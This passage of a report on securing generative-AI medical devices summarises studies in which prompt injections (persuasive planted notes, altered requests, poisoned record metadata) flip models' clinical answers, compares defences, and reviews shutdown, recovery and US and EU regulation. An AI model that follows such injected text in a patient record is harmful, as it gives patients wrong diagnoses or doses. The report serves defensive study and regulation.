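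Fixed rules could then use that result. In the example, ordinary software could compare every recommended dose with a limit for the patient's kidney function. This would block many of the 60 altered recommendations, whatever the system instructions contained. UpDoc's fixed dosing protocol applies the same principle. But a rule can't easily check whether a paragraph puts enough emphasis on the risk of bleeding.

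A clinician's confirmation is a weaker safeguard than it sounds because people tend to trust automated recommendations too readily (automation bias). It probably works better if the screen shows the patient's source data beside the recommendation, so the clinician has something independent to check it against.

### Why separating instructions from data is not enough

Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, tested seven existing defences against prompt injection on 591 questions from a US medical licensing exam. Each question included an added passage that argued for a wrong answer. Two of the eight attacks gave the model instructions, while the other six used persuasive passages written in the style of clinical text.

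The table gives the share of previously correct answers that changed to the attacker's choice. The results are for one system, in which several AI agents can discuss a case, running on two models.

| Defence | Qwen3.8-27B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 60.9% |
| Markers around the untrusted text | 27.8% | 62.0% |
| Warning in the prompt | 18.7% | 61.1% |
| Software that finds and removes injected text | 15.0% | 23.9% |
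| Model trained to resist injection | Not tested | 54.7% |
| Checking clinical judgments against findings | 3.7% | 7.4% |

Markers around the untrusted text didn't help. Without an attack, the specially trained model answered only 61.9 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 81.4 per cent for the ordinary version. The best existing defences stopped attacks that gave instructions. But a note that contained no command, and only attributed the wrong answer to a consensus of specialists, still succeeded in 31 per cent of cases with Qwen and 44 per cent with Llama.

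The team's own defence, in the last row, sorts the record into findings, such as symptoms and test results, and judgments, such as diagnoses and recommendations. If a judgment supports the system's answer or rules out an alternative, a model checks all the judgments against the findings and removes those without support. The system then answers again. The check uses only the findings because an injected opinion could otherwise be used as evidence for itself.

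The defence was less effective on free-text answers. It cut Qwen's rate of harmful answers from 26.5 to 14.1 per cent on the indirect attacks from MPIB, the benchmark by Lee and colleagues. On a smaller set of exam questions, an attacker who could see each answer and rewrite the text up to five times still succeeded in 27 to 35 per cent of cases. The defence also discards some good advice. Adding a true note raised Qwen's accuracy from 89 to 98 per cent without the defence, but only to 93 per cent with it.

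Sakib and colleagues assume that the findings are genuine, so the defence would treat a false kidney result as evidence.

### A clinical workflow under 500 attacks

*Why Trust Your Agent?* (Kearns, 2026) tested several safeguards together in an application that writes hospital reports, including some on whether a patient has Covid-19. In the original design, a single AI agent had every tool and all the data, and the application assembled the agent's input from copies that a user could edit on the way to the server.

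The redesign divided the work among four agents. One chose the steps, one found the patient's records, one compared chest X-rays and one wrote the report. The server assembled their inputs, and each agent could use only the tools on its list. Software screened incoming requests for suspicious wording, and a final check looked for unauthorised tool use.

Kearns wrote 20 attack scenarios for each of three routes: the metadata of retrieved X-ray records, free-text fields in the patient's notes, and requests that a user altered in transit. Each scenario ran once on each of five small, inexpensive models. The redesign removed the third route, so Kearns ran 300 attacks on the original design and 200 on the new one. All the patient records were synthetic. The table shows how many of the 20 attacks by each route succeeded.

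| Model | Altered requests: original only | Free-text fields: original → redesign | Retrieved records: original → redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 15 | 11 → 7 | 4 → 2 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 13 | 8 → 4 | 10 → 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12 | 10 → 7 | 7 → 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12 | 6 → 3 | 4 → 2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 7 | 7 → 4 | 6 → 2 |
| All five, out of 100 | 59 | 42 → 25 | 31 → 10 |

Twenty attacks per route are too few to rank the models. Four successes in 20, for example, are compatible with a true rate of about 8 to 42 per cent. The overall reductions are more reliable. When there was no attack, the redesign also raised the share of accurate reports from 72.5 to 86.5 per cent.

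The redesign worked best against attacks that needed something outside the agent's task, such as another patient's record or an unauthorised tool. Successful attacks of this kind fell from 26 in 120 attempts to 3, and none of the 3 disclosed a patient's record. In six cases, the permission list blocked a model's attempt to use an unauthorised tool.

Of the 35 attacks that still succeeded, 32 changed the Covid-19 finding or its stated probability. The redesign barely affected such attacks when they came through the free-text fields, where 23 of 30 succeeded before it and 22 after. Two scenarios written as physicians' notes worked on every model in both designs. The report-writing agent was supposed to read clinical notes and state a diagnosis, so these attacks needed no extra permission.

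Kearns recommends against relying on the language model to report the most important values. The application already used a separate image classifier to estimate the probability of Covid-19, but the language model copied that number into the report and could change it in the process. Ordinary software could insert the number after the model finished writing, then flag any sentence that contradicted it. Nobody has yet tested this in the application.

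The original design was unusually exposed to attack, so a better-built product might gain less from the same changes. Kearns was also the only person who scored the attacks, and knew which design had produced each result. The study did not test attackers who adapted to the new defences.

### What confidential computing protects

Encryption usually protects data in storage and in transit, but a computer normally has to decrypt the data in its memory to work on them. Someone with enough control over a cloud server could read a patient's record at that point or alter the model's input. Confidential computing prevents this by keeping data encrypted in main memory and decrypting them only inside a protected area of the processor, which even the cloud company's administrators can't access.

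Amanna and Shinde propose a design for medical AI on this basis. Before the hospital sends any data, the server proves cryptographically that its hardware is genuine and that it is running the authorised software, a process called remote attestation. The server accepts only signed software packages and keeps an audit log of each important action. The design would protect against a dishonest administrator or an intruder who tried to swap the software.

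The design would not stop a malicious note in a patient's record. The note arrives through the approved connection, and the protected area decrypts it and passes it to the model like any other note. Attestation would succeed because the software is exactly what the manufacturer approved, and it would also succeed with an approved model that somebody had poisoned during training. The design also scans the model's output for patient information that should not be there, but this scan would not catch a wrong dose. Amanna and Shinde work for Google Cloud, whose products make up the design, and they present no test of it.

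### Switching off a device that still works

When a device still works but may be giving altered advice, staff have to decide whether switching it off would do more harm than leaving it on. They don't face this decision with a device that has failed, because they have to replace it anyway.

In the continuing example, the attack causes 2.4 serious injuries a month. If the hospital switches the device off, clinicians make 10,000 decisions a month without it. Suppose one in 2,000 of those decisions leads to a serious injury that the device would have prevented. A two-day shutdown then does little harm, but a month-long one causes 5 serious injuries, about twice as many as the attack. A full shutdown is safer than leaving the altered device on for the same period only if fewer than about one in 4,200 decisions leads to such an injury.

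The hospital could do much less harm by switching off only the advice for patients with kidney disease. This would affect 100 decisions a month and, at the same rate, cause 0.05 serious injuries. But staff would first need to know which patients the attack affects, and an attacker who could still edit the instructions might target another group. Until investigators have closed the attacker's route in, a short full shutdown may be safer if clinicians can manage without the device.

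Other partial measures include stopping the device from acting without approval and having a pharmacist check its high-risk recommendations. With UpDoc, the manufacturer could in principle turn off the conversational agent and let patients enter their readings by hand.

Chase, Christey Coley and colleagues (2026) warn in *Cybersecurity Risk Analysis for Medical Devices in the Era of Evolving Technologies* that altered data or code in a device's cloud service can lead to wrong diagnoses or treatment at many facilities. Shutting the service down would also affect them all. A ransomware attack on the cloud services of Elekta, a company whose systems support cancer treatment, affected more than 170 facilities. Chase and colleagues recommend contingency plans and contracts that set out each party's responsibilities.

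Patel, Kannathasan and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical-Protocol-Aware Cyber Resilience for Connected Clinical Technologies Under AI-Enabled Adversarial Conditions*, simulated the timing of such decisions. Their October 2026 model contains 100 invented systems in five clinical groups, and a compromise can spread along the links between them for three rounds. Responders isolate the systems with the highest priority first:

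priority = clinical relevance × protocol dependency × patient contact × criticality

Each factor runs from 0 to 1, so a system that scores 0.9 on all four has a priority of 0.66, while one that scores 0.5 on all four has a priority of 0.06. The average clinical impact was 3.41 on the team's index when responders could isolate ten systems at once, and 4.23, or 24 per cent higher, when they waited two rounds.

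The index has no unit and isn't a count of patients. The team chose the probabilities instead of measuring them, and the model leaves out patients' conditions, backup equipment and recovery. It also assumes that isolation is harmless, which favours early action. In a hospital, cutting a connection could interrupt monitoring or treatment during a procedure. Patel and colleagues, most of whom work for the security company MediTechSafe, therefore advise hospitals to decide in advance which connections staff can cut at once and which need a clinician's agreement, rather than always isolating a device immediately.

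The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026) covers manual fallback procedures. Any such procedure has to specify who may switch the device off and how clinicians will work without it.

### Restoring the device and finding the patients

After containing the attack, the manufacturer can return the device to an earlier version. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Sector Publishes Previews to AI Cybersecurity Guidances* (2025) calls for secure model backups that an organisation can verify before restoring them. For a generative device, the backup must also include the system instructions, document library, filters and settings, because restoring a clean model would not remove an altered guideline.

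To restore the device, the manufacturer has to choose a version from before the attack began. It also has to block the access the attacker used, for example by cancelling a stolen login, or the attacker can make the same change again. If the device uses a hosted model, the supplier may have withdrawn the old version, and the manufacturer would then have to test a newer one before the device can return to use.

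Restoring the device does not help patients who have already received bad advice. Suppose the attack on patients with kidney disease ran for two months, during which the device made 20,000 recommendations. Of these, 200 were for patients with kidney disease, and 120 of those were altered. Clinicians accepted 48 of the altered recommendations, and about 5 patients suffered serious injuries.

The manufacturer could rerun the stored requests on the clean version and compare the answers, but some would differ through normal variation. If the clean device gives a materially different answer 5 per cent of the time anyway, rerunning all 20,000 requests would flag about 1,100, most of them false alarms. If investigators know that the attack concerned kidney disease, they can rerun 200 requests about that disease and flag about 124, nearly all of them genuine.

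Investigating an altered device requires detailed logs. For each answer, investigators need the full input, the retrieved passages, the versions of the model and instructions, the text before and after filtering, and what the clinician did next. Gaps in the logs limited even Kearns' experiment. The redesign stopped 43 attacks that had worked on the original, but Kearns could not link 31 of them to a particular safeguard, partly because the final output check had kept no record of its decisions.

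The logs also have to be protected from the attacker. Patel and colleagues cite news reports that AI-assisted testing had found possible weaknesses in the audit trails of Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records. If an attacker can edit the record of who changed what, investigators may have to treat every patient from the period as possibly affected.

The manufacturer can see which hospitals received altered answers, but usually only a hospital can find out whether a patient took the recommended drug. Clinicians should first contact patients who are still following the altered advice, since stopping a dangerous dose may prevent an injury. They also need to contact patients who have changed doctors, because the new doctor's records may repeat the wrong recommendation without showing that it came from a device.

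## What do regulators ask of manufacturers?

Device law in the United States and the European Union requires manufacturers to protect their products against cyber attacks. However, most of what US regulators have written specifically about attacks on AI consists of recommendations and ideas they want comments on. Manufacturers can depart from a recommendation if they satisfy the law in another way, but regulators can keep a product that breaks the law off the market.

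### What US law requires

Congress passed Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022. It covers "cyber devices", meaning devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to attack. A generative-AI device that sends queries to a model on another company's servers qualifies.

A company that applies to market a cyber device must give FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, including a procedure for coordinating their disclosure. It must maintain processes that provide reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure. It must also issue updates, as soon as possible for critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks. The company must also supply a software bill of materials, which lists the commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components in the device.

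The bill of materials is most useful for conventional software, because engineers can compare each component with a database of known flaws. The law does not mention system instructions, retrieved guidelines or training data, so the list could remain accurate after an attacker rewrote the instructions. The general duty to keep the device secure still covers those parts, but the manufacturer must work out how to fulfil it.

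Section 524B took effect in March 2023 and applies when a company submits an application. It therefore does not cover an older device until the manufacturer makes a change that needs a new application. It may also not cover products in the TEMPO pilot, which need no premarket authorisation, although FDA could make security a condition of taking part.

### What FDA recommends

In *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, FDA recommends ways to meet these duties. The agency updated this guidance in February 2026 to match new, binding quality-management rules. It advises manufacturers to analyse threats to the whole system, try to break into it, and show how the device protects its code and data, records security events and recovers from an attack. The advice applies to all kinds of devices, from infusion pumps to chatbots.

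FDA was more specific about AI in a January 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. It lists threats such as data poisoning and model evasion, in which an attacker crafts an input to make the model give a wrong answer. It also lists deliberately overfitting a model, so that it performs poorly on new patients, and introducing bias or a gradual decline in performance. The other examples, leaked data and the theft or reconstruction of a model, mainly threaten confidentiality. The list omits prompt injection. Model evasion is the closest example, but the draft describes it as causing wrong classifications, which doesn't fully cover a hidden sentence that gives a chatbot a new task.

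Even a final version would not bind manufacturers, since FDA explains in the draft that "should" in its guidance means something is recommended but not required. When FDA announced the draft, it said the document was "not for implementation at this time". The draft drew 46 comments, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Two trade associations, AdvaMed and MDMA, asked for a comprehensive revision, and AdvaMed argued that a single approach would not suit devices that vary so much in complexity and risk. FDA does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026.

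Organisations outside FDA also offer voluntary advice. AAMI, an association that develops standards for medical technology, published the consensus report CR515 in 2025. The 2026 paper by Chase and colleagues on cybersecurity risk analysis comes from MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government.

### What FDA is considering

The August 2026 discussion paper has even less force than a draft. FDA states that the paper does not convey the agency's expectations for evidence in future applications or address whether existing law would allow the approaches it describes. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that responses to the paper would inform future guidance, and Covington cautioned that formal guidance might be several steps away.

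FDA's main idea is to assess a generative device somewhat as medicine assesses doctors, with standard tests followed by observation in increasingly realistic settings. Innolitics describes ten groups of tests. One of them, "scope maintenance and boundary adherence", covers prompt injection, emotional manipulation and long conversations that drift away from the device's purpose. A device that refuses too many legitimate requests would also fail, which would penalise a manufacturer that tried to resist attacks by making its device refuse most questions.

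A device can stay within its scope and still give wrong advice. For example, a device that advises on blood thinners might read a letter containing a hidden instruction and recommend restarting the drug a week too early. The advice is still about blood thinners, so a test that checked only scope would miss the attack. FDA's list includes separate tests of clinical knowledge and of doses adjusted for weight or kidney function. A manufacturer would learn more by combining tests, for example by adding injected text to the dosing cases and checking whether the dose changes.

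Tests before sale can't detect changes an attacker makes to the device later. FDA is considering three kinds of monitoring for devices in use: repeating the original tests, having independent clinicians review a sample of real answers, and watching for gradual changes in performance. It also asks whether AI "supervisory agents" could do some of this work. An agent that read the same patient records as the device might be vulnerable to the same hidden instructions.

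Whether repeated testing detects an attack depends on the pass mark. Suppose the test set has 1,000 cases, 10 of them about patients with kidney disease, and the device must answer 88 per cent correctly. The attack in the kidney disease example would lower the overall score only to about 89.5 per cent, so the altered device would still pass. If the manufacturer instead tested 100 kidney cases and set a separate pass mark for them, the device would score about 36 per cent and fail. FDA's list includes performance in subgroups, but the examples Innolitics gives are demographic groups, dialects, accents and levels of literacy. Manufacturers would need to test clinical subgroups as well.

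FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for more monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this trade, arguing that a premarket study captures one version of a model in one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. The firm has an interest in the outcome, since it helps companies bring such devices to market and has promoted the idea since 2024. Lenz is more doubtful, because FDA has offered a similar trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice, and requirements for monitoring after sale may need new legal powers. The trade would also make patients more dependent on monitoring, which could take months to detect a narrow attack.

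Lenz points out that existing quality rules require manufacturers to verify a released device again when they change its design, but a generative device's performance may drift without a design change. An attacker who edits the device would not trigger this check either, because the manufacturer would not know that anything had changed.

### Supplier updates and files on foundation models

FDA would evaluate the finished device, so the manufacturer remains responsible for a foundation model that another company can change. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that a third-party model can affect which requests a device refuses and how the manufacturer controls versions.

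In the discussion paper, FDA asks how manufacturers should handle changes that a model's developer makes. One option is to test the updated device against the same standards as before. A manufacturer could include these tests in a predetermined change control plan, which FDA approves in advance so that the company can make specified changes without a new application. Innolitics advises manufacturers to negotiate contracts that keep them on a fixed version of the model and require notice of changes. Such a contract would also help to detect attacks, because any unannounced change in the model would be a reason to investigate.

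The agency also suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information with it. With the developer's permission, a device manufacturer could then refer to the file in its own application without seeing the confidential information. According to Innolitics, the file could describe the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in health care and its guardrails. It could also say whether audit logs are available and include commitments to announce updates. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that filing would not authorise the model for any use, and that manufacturers would still have to show that their own devices are safe and effective.

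FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" such information and asks what would make the files useful. Even a complete file could not reveal poisoned data that the developer had missed, but it could help investigators after an attack, particularly if the developer had committed to keeping logs.

### What the public comments asked for

According to RAPS's *GenAI*, FDA received more than 500 comments, over ten times as many as it received on the January 2025 draft. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the comments came from patients, health care providers and device companies.

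Groups representing providers want manufacturers to be responsible for the safety and performance of their tools, arguing that manufacturers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). This argument is strong where an attacker has altered the model or the system instructions, which a hospital usually can't inspect. It is weaker where the attacker has used a hospital employee's password, put a false letter in a patient's record or broken into a sensor that the hospital chose.

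The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation whose members include device manufacturers and model developers, broadly supports FDA's two-axis approach to risk but wants clear criteria for applying it. It warns that without them, small differences in how a company describes its device could lead to very different requirements. It also asks FDA not to assume that a device is riskier because patients use it. It says the assessment should consider how the device's output leads to a clinical action, including any check by a qualified person before that action.

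That is a sensible way to assess ordinary errors, but an attack can change the route, for example by stopping referrals to a clinician. The Chamber's comments on risk cover the consequences of wrong outputs in general and do not discuss attacks separately. Its proposal to evaluate specific clinical tasks instead of general "competency" could still help, because a narrow attack is easier to detect in the results for one task than in an overall score.

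Patients and companies disagreed in an earlier FDA consultation on how AI devices perform in real use. MedTech Dive reported that patients wanted stronger reporting after sale, while medical groups said that manufacturers should be responsible for that reporting. Device companies asked FDA to use its existing rules. In the *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025), written on behalf of nearly 5,000 hospitals and other health care organisations, the American Hospital Association asked FDA to concentrate on higher-risk devices and to address the lack of money and infrastructure for monitoring, according to the trade magazine 24x7. Small hospitals could find it especially hard to review hundreds of recommendations a month.

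No widely noticed comment appears to be devoted to attacks that silently change a device's advice, though some of the 500 comments may well discuss them. Innolitics planned to submit a comment and has advised manufacturers since 2024 to test their devices against prompt injection. But it most wanted companies to comment on the trade-off between evidence before sale and monitoring afterwards.

### What European law requires

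The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which already applies, requires manufacturers in Annex I to develop software according to the state of the art, taking information security into account. They must also protect devices, as far as possible, against unauthorised access that could keep them from functioning as intended. This second duty clearly covers an intruder who rewrites the system instructions. A patient who sends a false letter through the usual channel may not have gained unauthorised access, so the manufacturer would have to address that threat under its general duty to manage risk.

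Article 15 of the EU's AI Act addresses behaviour-altering attacks more directly. High-risk AI systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to "alter their use, outputs or performance". Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components and inputs designed to cause model errors. The article does not name prompt injection, but the last category is broad enough to include it. Most generative medical devices would count as high-risk, because the Medical Device Regulation generally requires an outside body to assess software that informs diagnosis or treatment.

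Article 15 does not yet apply to medical devices. The original AI Act set a date of 2 August 2027 for AI in such products. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, puts the final deadline at 2 August 2028. In December 2025, the Commission also proposed changes to device law under which the Act's high-risk requirements would no longer apply directly to medical devices. A manufacturer planning a product for 2028 therefore can't be sure which law will contain its AI security duties.

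Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to protect them with adequate cybersecurity. FDA, by contrast, is considering a file that foundation-model developers could submit voluntarily.

### How an altered device could escape reporting

In the United States and the EU, reporting duties depend mainly on harm or malfunction, and an attack that leaves the device running can hide both.

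| Duty | What triggers a report | Deadline | How an altered device could escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| US manufacturers | A device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or a malfunction would be likely to do so if it happened again | Usually 30 days; 5 working days for some urgent problems | Nobody connects the injury with the advice |
| US hospitals | A device may have contributed to a death or serious injury | 10 working days | Staff blame the illness, and the law does not require them to report malfunctions alone |
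| EU manufacturers | An incident led, or might lead, to death or a serious decline in health | Usually 15 days; 10 for deaths and 2 for serious threats to public health | The altered advice looks reasonable |
| EU manufacturers, trends | A statistically significant rise in less serious incidents | No fixed number of days | Too few patients are affected to change the trend |

The deadlines start only when the manufacturer or hospital learns of the event. In the kidney disease example, no deadline would start if doctors blamed every injury on the disease.

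A complaint might not lead to a report either. US rules define a malfunction as a device's failure to meet its performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. If the specification is 88 per cent overall accuracy, the altered device still meets it. The event may still be reportable, because the device is not performing as intended for patients with kidney disease. But an employee who checks only the specification could close the complaint.

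Some security fixes can also go unreported. Manufacturers must usually tell FDA when they correct a device to reduce a risk to health. Under its 2016 guidance, however, FDA does not intend to enforce this requirement for a security vulnerability if the manufacturer knows of no resulting deaths or serious injuries, informs customers within 30 days, fixes the problem within 60 days and belongs to an organisation that shares information about threats. This encourages quick repairs, but a manufacturer may know of no injuries only because it hasn't traced the patients who received altered advice.

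The American Hospital Association also told FDA that adverse event reporting misses problems specific to AI, according to 24x7. The EU's AI Act limits its own incident reports for medical devices to breaches of fundamental rights, so it would not solve this problem.

The reporting rules in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act would suit silent attacks better. Since September 2026, manufacturers of many connected products have had to report severe security incidents, including those that threaten the integrity of important data or functions, even if no one is hurt. An early warning is due within 24 hours of the manufacturer learning of the incident. The Act excludes medical devices, so a company might have to report tampering with a wellness app sooner than tampering with a device that recommends insulin doses. The Commission's December 2025 proposal would introduce a similar duty for medical devices.

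### Products outside device law

Decision-support software can fall outside US device law if clinicians can independently review the basis for its advice, but not if it analyses medical images. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January to replace a version from three weeks earlier, explains how the agency interprets these conditions. Independent review offers little protection if an attacker has altered the guideline that the software retrieves, because the basis that clinicians review is then no longer genuine.

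Devices that a hospital or other health institution makes and uses itself are exempt from many of the EU's usual requirements, but they must still meet the safety and security requirements in Annex I.

General chatbots readily give advice that resembles a medical device's output, but whether they legally count as medical devices depends on what their makers intend them to be used for. An attacker who edits a general chatbot's instructions so that it starts recommending drug doses does not change the maker's intention. The chatbot could then give thousands of people dangerous treatment advice without becoming a medical device, and its maker would have no duty under device law to report the attack.
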